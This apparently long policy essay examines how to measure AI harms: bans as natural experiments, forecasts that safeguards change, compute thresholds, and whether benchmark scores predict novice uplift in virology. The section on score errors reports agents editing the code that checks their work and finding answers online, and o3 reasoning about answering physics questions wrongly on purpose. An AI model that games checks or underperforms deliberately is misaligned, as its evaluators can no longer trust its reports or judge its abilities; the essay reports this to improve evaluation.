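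Suppose monthly fraud reports rise from 200 to 300 in a country that gets a model in January, and from 100 to 140 in a country that doesn't have it yet. If, without the model, reports in the first country would have risen by the same number as in the second, they would have reached 240, and the model accounts for 60 reports. If they would have risen by the same percentage, they would have reached 280, and the model accounts for only 20. Data from earlier years can show which assumption used to hold, but not whether it still does.

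Companies also choose where to release first, and they may prefer places where AI use is already growing fast. An accidental release avoids this problem. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) treats the sudden leak of an image-generating AI as a natural experiment, an event that divided people into groups much as an experimenter would have. The paper notes that before October 2022 China had no domestic provider of generative AI and that people there had trouble reaching foreign ones.

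The harder problem with fraud is that it crosses borders. A criminal in a country with the model can defraud people in a country without it, so reports rise in both and comparing them understates the model's effect. The analyst would have to sort cases by the criminal's location, which the police often don't know.

If every country gets a model on the same day, the analyst can only extend the earlier trend and attribute any departure from it to AI. Luu and Samuel (2025) did this in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* for the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. One website's weekly reports of malicious internet addresses jumped by 1.12 million, about a quarter of the level at the time. Another website's weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by about 722, and this jump remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the price of Bitcoin.

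Both jumps are in the number of reports, and companies can connect their security systems to the first website, so a few large new contributors could raise its count without any new attacks. The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, may also have led to more scams and more reports. In the data on internet addresses, the later decline of 16,670 a week is a change in the weekly trend, so it accumulates to about 800,000 reports a week over the remaining 48 weeks. That is enough to cancel most of the initial jump, although Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial beside it. But the estimate is too uncertain to show that there was a decline at all.

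Criminals' own conversations are also evidence against an immediate effect. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorts discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, into stages of fraud. In the 58 months before ChatGPT's release, nobody mentioned AI in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money. The first mentions came 18 and 27 months after the release, and only 8 of more than 1,000 entries in those stages involved AI. Posts may lag behind what criminals do, and the malicious addresses cover much more than fraud. Still, if AI had caused a large jump within weeks, some sign of it would probably have appeared in these discussions before mid-2024.

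### Bans and outages

Taking AI away can be as informative as introducing it. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. Comparing Italy with nearby countries shows the effect of losing ChatGPT if nothing else changed in Italy at the same time and Italians actually lost access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, from a base of 2.4 percent, and then recovered. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

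A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this result with an analysis of more than 36,000 users that also included Spain. It found no systematic effect of the ban on the overall output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. The ban was the same in both versions, but the researchers had changed which users they included and what they counted as output. Anyone using a natural experiment to study harm should commit to both choices before seeing the results.

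The ban was also easy to avoid. Other AI tools were still available, and Italians could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The 2023 version found that the use of tools for getting around censorship rose. As with the effect of access at Alibaba, the estimates therefore measure the effect of the ban, and going without AI might have had a larger effect. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban, using programmers in France or Portugal for comparison. It also examined the lifting of the ban, which is a useful check because a real effect of losing access should reverse when access returns. The paper warns that users in these countries may still differ in ways that bias the result.

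To study the ban's effect on harm, an analyst could compare phishing emails sent from Italy and from France before, during and after it. Finding no difference would mean little, because criminals are probably more used to VPNs than programmers are and could use them to get around the ban. An unexpected outage gives people less time to arrange a substitute, but one that lasts a few hours is too short to affect a crime that takes weeks to prepare.

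### Outcomes that AI should not affect

Another way to look for a confounder is to measure a negative control, which is something the confounder would change but AI would not. Suppose reports of online romance scams to a police portal rise by 40 percent in the year after a model's release, while reports to the same portal of bank cards copied at gas pumps rise by 30 percent. AI is little help in copying a card at a pump, so the 30 percent probably reflects better reporting, more crime in general, or both. If these shared causes raised both kinds of report by the same percentage, AI could account for only a further rise of about 8 percent in romance scam reports (1.40 divided by 1.30 is about 1.08).

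The control fails if AI also affects it. For example, criminals might switch from copying cards to romance scams because AI makes the scams more profitable. Reports of copied cards would then grow more slowly, and the comparison would exaggerate AI's effect on scams. Even a good control can reveal only the confounders it shares with the harm. Luu and Samuel didn't use a control series, but they acknowledge that adding one to their method would help rule out other explanations.

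False dates provide a similar check. An analyst could repeat Luu and Samuel's calculation as if ChatGPT had come out in March or June 2022. If she found jumps of similar size on those dates, the jump in November would be poor evidence about AI.

### Harm that a warning prevents

Warnings are hard to score because people act on them. Suppose an indicator flags ten models, each with a 20 percent chance of causing serious harm if the developers take no further precautions, so the expected number of harmful events is two. The developers then add safeguards that halve the risk, and one event occurs. The warning was accurate, and the safeguards it prompted prevented one event on average, but someone who scored it by comparing the one event with the expected two would conclude that it exaggerated the risk by a factor of two.

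With ten models, it is easy to avoid wrongly rejecting the forecast, because one event or none would happen about 38 percent of the time even at the full 20 percent risk. A larger sample makes the problem worse. With 100 flagged models and ten events, a scorer who ignores the safeguards would reject the forecast with great confidence. The safeguards can also make the indicator look useless for ranking. If they cut the flagged models' risk to 10 percent, and unflagged models have a 10 percent risk without extra safeguards, both groups will cause harm equally often.

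The claim form for OpenAI's cyber tests has the same weakness. Safeguards that halved the risk would raise the chance of rejecting a correct claim from 4 percent to about 21 percent.

Medical researchers know this problem well, as the title *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* suggests (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019). Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather, a warning about a patient changes what doctors do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore look the least accurate.

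They also describe the opposite problem. In their hypothetical example, a model gives a certain kind of patient a 9 percent chance of survival, and the hospital withholds an expensive treatment from anyone below 10 percent. Those patients die, and the next version of the model gives similar patients no chance of survival. A warning about an AI model could seem to confirm itself in a milder way, because investigators may search harder for misuse of a flagged model and so find more.

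Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, used simulated patients to measure how much treatment distorts validation. The predictions they tested were correct for people without treatment. When half of the patients, mostly those at higher risk, received a treatment that halved their odds of a bad outcome, the number of bad outcomes was 76 percent of the number predicted. When three-quarters received a treatment that cut the odds by 70 percent, it was 49 percent.

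Forecasters can also excuse any false alarm by claiming that the harm was averted. A 20 percent risk halved by safeguards and a 10 percent risk with useless safeguards produce the same number of events on average. A forecaster who credits safeguards for a quiet year needs separate evidence of how well they work, and should state the size of their effect before the year begins.

### Scoring a forecast that people acted on

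Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "predictions under interventions", which give the risk under each possible action. For the ten flagged models, the forecast would be 20 percent without extra safeguards and 10 percent with them. The analyst can test the 10 percent forecast against the one event that occurred, but needs models that didn't get the safeguards to test the 20 percent forecast.

Developers protect the models that worry them most, so an analyst can't just leave out the protected models, as she could if safeguards were assigned at random. Suppose there are 50 high-risk and 50 low-risk models, and developers add safeguards to 40 of the high-risk ones and 10 of the low-risk ones. Among the unprotected models, 3 of the 10 high-risk ones and 4 of the 40 low-risk ones cause harm. That is 7 out of 50, or 14 percent, which understates the risk because most of the high-risk models are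 missing.

Weighting corrects for the excluded protected models by using the unprotected ones to represent them. Only one in five high-risk models is unprotected, so each counts as five. Four in five low-risk models are unprotected, so each counts as 1.25. The weighted total is 20 harmful models out of 100, so 20 percent was the right average forecast. In Pajouheshnia and colleagues' simulations, this method returned the ratio of observed to expected outcomes to 1.00 when its assumptions held.

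Weighting patients to correct for treatment works badly when treatment follows a strict rule. In one simulation, 95 percent of patients above a risk threshold were treated. The few who weren't got very large weights, and the results varied widely between simulated datasets. The method also fails when doctors base treatment on something the analyst can't see. In the worst such case, the corrected ratio was 0.38, which was further from the right answer of 1.00 than the 0.76 obtained by ignoring treatment.

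AI policies may well have both problems. If a company adds safeguards to every model above a capability threshold, there are no comparable models without them. The company may also act on reports of misuse that outsiders never see. Models that anyone can download lack some of these safeguards, but they may attract different users, so they are an imperfect comparison.

Safeguards can also begin months after release. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, handle the medical version of this problem by following each patient only until treatment departs from the plan under study, then giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on it. They adapt the Brier score and measures of calibration and ranking to this approach, and try it on liver transplants. To use it for AI, an analyst would need a dated record of every safeguard and the developer's reasons for adding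 it.

Refitting the forecast to recent data is easier but can be dangerous. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients and treatments change. But if an analyst refits the forecast for the flagged AI models to data from years when they had safeguards, the forecast will put their risk at 10 percent. A developer who then drops the safeguards as unnecessary will double that risk.

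The most convincing test is to assign the warnings at random. Van Geloven and colleagues propose comparing patient outcomes at hospitals that use a prediction model with outcomes at hospitals that don't. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. This is a bigger problem for AI, where a company may replace a model within months.

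A company could run a faster version with user accounts. When its monitor gives an account a moderate suspicion score, the company could decide at random whether staff see the warning, while still acting on every high score. Investigators who don't know which warnings staff saw would then compare confirmed misuse in the two groups. The trial would be ethical only if the company didn't know whether acting on moderate scores helps. It would also miss any criminal who moved to another company's model after being blocked.

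## Testing a training-compute threshold

Legislatures don't assign compute thresholds at random, so researchers have to test the claims behind them one at a time. A threshold depends on three claims: that people can measure a model's training compute, that compute predicts capability, and that capability predicts harm. There is less evidence for each claim than for the one before it.

### Measuring compute

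A developer can calculate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model usually takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This total is above the European Union's threshold and below California's.

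*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates training compute from the number of chips and how long they run. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. The company that supplies the chips can check a training run's total without seeing the model or its data.

Outsiders without that access often have to guess. In July 2024, the AI developer Cohere said in a policy briefing, *The Limits of Thresholds*, that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in law. Around the same time, Heim and Koessler listed one model, Inflection-2, with officially reported compute above 10^25 FLOP, and three more, including GPT-4, that outsiders estimated were above that level.

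The largest gap is in the newest closed models, whose developers keep the details private. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the research organization Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, so the count includes no models from 2026. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP, but that doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra exceeds California's threshold. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), some companies may not track the exact figure.

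### Does compute predict capability?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More compute was clearly associated with higher scores. They estimated that a model scoring 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute. But compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores across the models.

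Much of the remaining variation was between individual models, even from the same company. After Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, could therefore outscore an inefficient one trained with 10^26 FLOP, the California threshold.

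Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They calculated this figure for two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, by dividing each model's score into the parts due to compute, shared methods and the developer's own techniques. It doesn't measure differences among leading models, though it is easy to misread that way. Compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold in their data, which makes any difference in efficiency look small. The result is good evidence that a huge increase in compute brings a large gain in ability, but it doesn't help much in comparing two models that are close to a threshold.

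Cohere gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. These examples are weaker evidence than they appear, because 8B and 180B are parameter counts, not measures of training compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on more text. Cohere also says that the models in its examples fall below the legal thresholds. The examples show that size is a poor way to rank ordinary models, but not whether the most dangerous abilities first appear in the largest training runs.

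### Does capability at that level predict harm?

For this link there is more argument than data. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with a model's error in training, error with capability, and capability with risk. Since none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Suppose the three correlations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then their product, about 0.25, and compute explains about 6 percent of the variation in risk. (The three values are invented.)

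The last correlation may not always be positive. People use more capable models more widely and for more important work, so failures do more damage, but these models also make fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show which effect is larger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says training compute has "limited predictive power as a proxy for risk" because it leaves out how companies distribute models and how many people adopt them.

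The threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in a 2023 US executive order, which has since been rescinded. Heim and Koessler believed that no existing model had reached it, so researchers couldn't then validate it by comparing past harms from models above and below it. They can make that comparison now, but growth in users and reporting would confound it.

Some dangerous abilities may also need far less compute. AI tools that specialize in biology, such as those that predict protein structure, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. The executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense, because there is little research on how these tools improve with scale and many more people can afford to build them.

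### Can a weak predictor be a good filter?

Heim and Koessler accept that compute predicts risk poorly, but defend it as a first filter. Regulators have to choose which models to examine before anyone has tested them, and compute is easy to measure, known early and verifiable by outsiders. Under their proposal, crossing the threshold would trigger only modest duties, mainly notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards to require, and developers could drop precautions that proved unnecessary. US environmental regulators similarly check the concentration of a contaminant before ordering a full risk assessment.

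Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that measuring danger directly in every new model, rather than only in those above a compute threshold, would mean thousands of pointless evaluations that only the largest companies could afford. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release.

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, opposed compute thresholds in a 2024 essay that Cohere's briefing draws on. She argued that better data, fine-tuning and new designs all improve models without a matching increase in compute, and that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to work around it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

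Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the purpose of the thresholds. They are partly right, since a threshold can be a useful filter even if it predicts harm badly. But Hooker's evidence about efficient small models still counts against their argument, because a threshold that misses capable models fails as a filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agrees that compute has most of the advantages Heim and Koessler claim, but still advises against using it alone.

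Experts mostly agree with that advice. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts gave an average rating of 1.20 to the statement that compute thresholds should not by themselves determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable, and 0.68 to using them to pick systems for further scrutiny. They gave an average of only 0.28 to the statement that some thresholds should be defined in terms of compute, and disagreed about it more than about any other statement.

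On picking systems for scrutiny, private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain the gap. But only about 25 private-sector respondents finished the survey, and Schuett and colleagues singled out the largest gaps among 98 statements, so the true difference is probably smaller.

### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

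Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the compute required falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, it will take 10^26 / r^t FLOP. The requirement will fall to 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log r years, which is 2.1 years if r is 3 and 1.3 years if r is 6.

Estimates of r vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures from 3 to 60. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Barnett's own organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates 1.6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6 and a range from 1 to 50.

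| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | None | Never |
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| Lowest figure cited by Barnett | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 50 times | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues' range is so wide because it depends on very few models. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, but to measure how much of the progress came from better methods, they had to estimate how much compute alone raises a model's score. They based that estimate on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because models in the same family share a training recipe. The estimates from two families were yearly reductions of 4 and 5 times, and the estimate from the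 third was 20 times. They don't know why the third is so different. They also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, an assumption they had too little data to test.

The other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed, which excludes better training data. Epoch AI suspects in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may account for most of the gains. MIRI tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know, since one dangerous model trained with little compute is enough to cause harm. But the figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for the different levels. A commenter on the forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, thinks 60 is too high but 3 is too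 low.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score depends heavily on how it is measured. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods shared across the industry reduced it by a factor of 7.5. Over roughly the same period, the least compute any major developer used to train a model that reached a fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, the factor was close to 8,000.

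Small developers may not benefit from every improvement, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, partly by extrapolation, that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes, the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scales. If that pattern continues, small developers will gain less than the averages imply, and progress could slow if the largest training runs stop growing.

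All of these rates come from tests of general ability. Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold gain from shared methods on a mathematics test, rather than 7.5-fold, so the rate for hacking or biology could also differ.

A regulator who accepts the central estimate of 6 would have to cut the threshold tenfold every 15 months to keep it tied to the same level of capability. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and that the price of computing halves about every two years. At these rates, a capability that costs $70 million today would cost about $1 million in two years. Lowering the threshold that fast would soon extend it to models trained by startups and universities, but if it stayed the same, increasingly capable models would fall below it.

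Heim and Koessler add that the efficiency rate is an upper limit on how quickly the threshold needs to fall. If defenders have adapted in the meantime, the same capability will do less damage. Tests might also show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it.

### How capable models end up below the threshold

*Beyond Training* (2026) says the European threshold does not address inference compute, the computing power a model uses to produce an answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. By those estimates, an enhanced model trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP could match an unenhanced model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

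In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected that such enhancements would not let models skip several generations, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. Later models make this look optimistic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at a high reasoning setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. By their average estimate of what compute alone adds, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times more training compute to close that gap. The figure ranges from 16 to more than 100, depending on which Llama family is used for the estimate. Longer reasoning explains only part of the gap, because OpenAI also improved how it trains models.

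*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If inference had half the weight of training, a model with a tenth of the training compute could make up the difference with 100 times the inference compute. The sum is a reasonable measure of ability but an awkward legal test, because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on how long each user lets the model work. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a regulator would have far more computers to watch. He also notes that enough inference to make a model dangerous might still require a large cluster.

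Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, makes it unclear which compute to count. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on training a large model, 10^24 on having it write training material, and 5 × 10^24 on training a small model on that material. The small model's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both legal thresholds, unless the count includes the large model's own training. The AI Act's explanatory text, as Heim and Koessler quote it, says to count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Its list of examples doesn't mention training the model that wrote the data.

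Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run. They say that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to that and rarely more than 14 percent, and that measuring every modified version would be a great burden. Those percentages date from 2024 and may now be too low, since gains increasingly come from training after the main run. Even if they still hold, counting fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, because a step that adds 1 percent to the compute can add much more than 1 percent to the capability.

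Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds are hard to evade deliberately because a developer who cuts compute also gets a weaker model. This holds for a developer far above the threshold, but one just above it could evade it with little loss in performance. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to just below 10^26 would lower a score of 50 percent by less than 1 percentage point, compared with about 9 points for a run cut from 3 × 10^26.

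Hiding a training run is riskier for a company than shortening it to stay under the threshold. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Barnett worries more about future methods that spread one training run across many small clusters, each of them legal.

### Counting what the filter catches

A training-compute threshold is a filter, and the right test is how well it separates dangerous models from harmless ones. This requires measuring what share of the models that experts later judge to have a dangerous capability were above the threshold, and how many harmless models were above it too.

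An invented example shows how efficiency affects the answer. Suppose a typical model needs 10^26 FLOP to acquire the capability. Developers release 100 models trained with just over 10^25 FLOP and 10 trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies. A year later, developers release the same number of models at each compute level, but any given capability takes one-sixth as much compute.

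| Expected result | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models among the 10 larger ones | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Dangerous models among the 100 smaller ones | 5.6 | 36.2 |
| Share of dangerous models above 10^26 FLOP | 58% | 21% |
| Harmless models above 10^26 FLOP | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmless models above 10^25 FLOP | 96.6 | 64.0 |

Although the larger models are much more likely to be dangerous, there are so many smaller ones that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses over 40 percent of the dangerous models this year and almost 80 percent next year. A threshold of 10^25 would catch them all in this example, but the regulator would have to examine 97 harmless models this year. That may be acceptable if missing a dangerous model is much worse than examining harmless ones. The higher threshold would do better if efficiency varied less among leading models than in Mertens and colleagues' data,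 which include many small models.

The real count is much less informative. A model's cyber ability can be defined as dangerous if it reaches OpenAI's High level. By June 2025, Epoch AI had reportedly counted at least 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Probably none of them would have reached High, since GPT-5 did poorly on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges two months later and the company didn't treat any model as High until February 2026. The threshold therefore included at least 30 models before it could have included one with dangerous cyber ability, though some of them may have been dangerous in other ways.

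OpenAI has rated at least two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, at High or above. If both used more than 10^25 FLOP, which is likely but unconfirmed, the filter caught two out of two. Even if the two cases were independent, a filter that catches only 22 percent of dangerous models would catch both 5 percent of the time. Without compute figures for the two models, we can't count how many California's threshold would have caught.

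Nobody knows how many dangerous models are below either threshold. If regulators test only the models above a threshold, they will find dangerous ones only there, and the threshold will seem to catch every dangerous model. In the invented example, a regulator who tested only the 10 larger models this year would find about eight dangerous ones and never learn of the other six. Modified versions of downloadable models add to the uncertainty, because anyone can produce them and few people test them.

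The European Commission could publish some of the missing numbers. Developers must notify it when a model crosses the threshold, and they may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission could count each argument it accepts as a false alarm and each model it designates from below the threshold as a miss. These records would still omit dangerous models the Commission never learned of, so it should also test a random sample of models below the threshold. In the invented example, a sample of 20 of the 100 smaller models would have about a 75 percent chance of including at least one of the six dangerous ones.

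## Testing whether capability scores predict what people can do

Sampling models from below a compute threshold helps a regulator only if the regulator has a good test of which ones are dangerous. Most such tests give a model questions or simulated tasks, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. A high score is a warning of harm only if people can do dangerous things with the model that they couldn't do without it. Relying on the score substitutes an easy measurement for one that is difficult or unethical to make, as medical researchers have done for decades, sometimes with disastrous results.

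### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is an early, easily measured outcome that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats, so many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose irregular beats had already responded to the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

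Irregular heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, which caused more deaths than the suppression prevented. It is easy to make the same mistake with a benchmark score. Models with higher scores may usually help novices more, but a developer can change a model's score without changing how much it helps them. The developer can raise the score by training the model on the test questions, or lower it by training the model to refuse them. Neither change is much evidence of what a determined user could get from the model.

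In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that a surrogate should meet. When the surrogate is a capability score, the "treatment" is giving people a newer AI model instead of an older one.

| Prentice's condition | For a heart drug | For a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Patients on the drug have fewer irregular beats | The newer model scores higher |
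| The treatment changes the outcome | Patients on the drug die less often | People with the newer model complete more of the task |
| The surrogate is related to the outcome | Patients with fewer irregular beats die less often | People complete more of the task with higher-scoring models |
| The surrogate accounts for the whole effect | Among patients with equally many irregular beats, the drug makes no difference to deaths | Among models with equal scores, it makes no difference which one people use |

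The condition that the surrogate account for the whole effect is very strict, because two models with equal scores may still differ in how clearly they explain a procedure or how often they refuse to explain it. The condition is also impossible to prove, because a study that finds no remaining difference may have been too small to detect one. If a trial finds no clear effect on the outcome, it can't show that the surrogate works, because it has no clear effect for the surrogate to account for.

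Statisticians later developed a more practical test, which checks across many trials whether the treatments with the largest effects on the surrogate also had the largest effects on the outcome. Researchers pooled 18 colon cancer trials with more than 20,000 patients and found that a treatment's effect on relapses and deaths within three years closely predicted its effect on survival at five years.

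To test whether a benchmark predicts what people can do, researchers would need many trials that give people different AI models and count how many complete a task. They could then plot the gain in completions against the models' benchmark scores. If the points lay close to a line, a regulator could use it to find the score above which a model would almost certainly help more people complete the task. Statisticians call this score the surrogate threshold effect, and it would be a much better basis for a capability threshold than a score chosen because experts find it worrying.

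### Errors in the score itself

A score may not measure the model's ability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs of what AI agents did during tests and checked the problems they found against reports by other evaluators. Some faults inflate scores, which leads to false alarms, and others deflate them, which can hide a dangerous model.

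Agents have inflated their scores by finding the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs and by editing the code that checks their work. Training a model on the test questions also inflates its score. Suppose a model can work out 40 percent of a test's questions, but its training data contained the answers to a fifth of all the questions. It will score 52 percent, because it gets all of that fifth right and 40 percent of the rest. The simplest check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls.

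Flawed questions usually lower scores. If a tenth of the answers in the marking key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score 90 percent. Kirgis and colleagues examined an airline customer service test for agents and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had cut the measured reliability of leading agents by nearly half. On another set of tasks, a scoring bug understated the ability of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent. Many tests also count refusals as failures, which is reasonable for measuring how well a company's safeguards work but understates what someone could do after getting around them.

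Of the ways a capability score can mislead, safety researchers worry most about a model underperforming on purpose. In one log, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because scoring too well would bring a penalty. In another, its reasoning raised the option of underperforming, but it then answered honestly. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have mistaken the wrong ones for a lack of ability and noticed nothing unusual about the honest one. Reading the reasoning helps as long as any plan to underperform appears there. A trial with human users may provide another check, because a novice's muddled question about a failed experiment looks less like a test.

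Even an accurate score can overstate how useful a model is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass a popular coding test.

### Novices at a computer

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has probably done more than any other benchmark to raise concern about biological weapons. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22 percent. METR reports that in early 2025, o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. If that means 34 of 36 experts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 98 percent.

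The strict scoring and test conditions make an average of 22 percent a better result than it sounds. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that questions in this format list 4 to 10 statements and that the answer must identify every true one, so someone who judges four out of five statements correctly scores zero. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, which they would do in a real laboratory.

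Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, studied how novices answer such questions using the models. They used eight biology benchmarks. For six of them, ten people with degrees in subjects such as English and film answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. For the other two, which involved coding, the researchers randomly assigned 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds to work with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

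| Task | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so novices with AI were about 3.5 times as accurate, while their odds of a correct answer were about four times as high. This large gain disappeared on Long-Form Virology, perhaps because both groups received the research paper that explained the method, which left less for the AI to add.

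Although the study covers many questions, ten participants supplied all the answers on six benchmarks, so one or two unusually good users of AI could have changed the results considerably. Participants also knew when they had access to AI, and a few of them found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online.

A more basic limit is that the study used the benchmark score as its outcome. It shows that people can get correct answers out of a model, but a novice can do that by copying. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49 percent and novices using AI scored 25 percent. On the pathogen test, novices using AI scored about the same as the average model. A model's score is therefore an unreliable guide even to what its users will score on the same questions.

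### Novices in a laboratory

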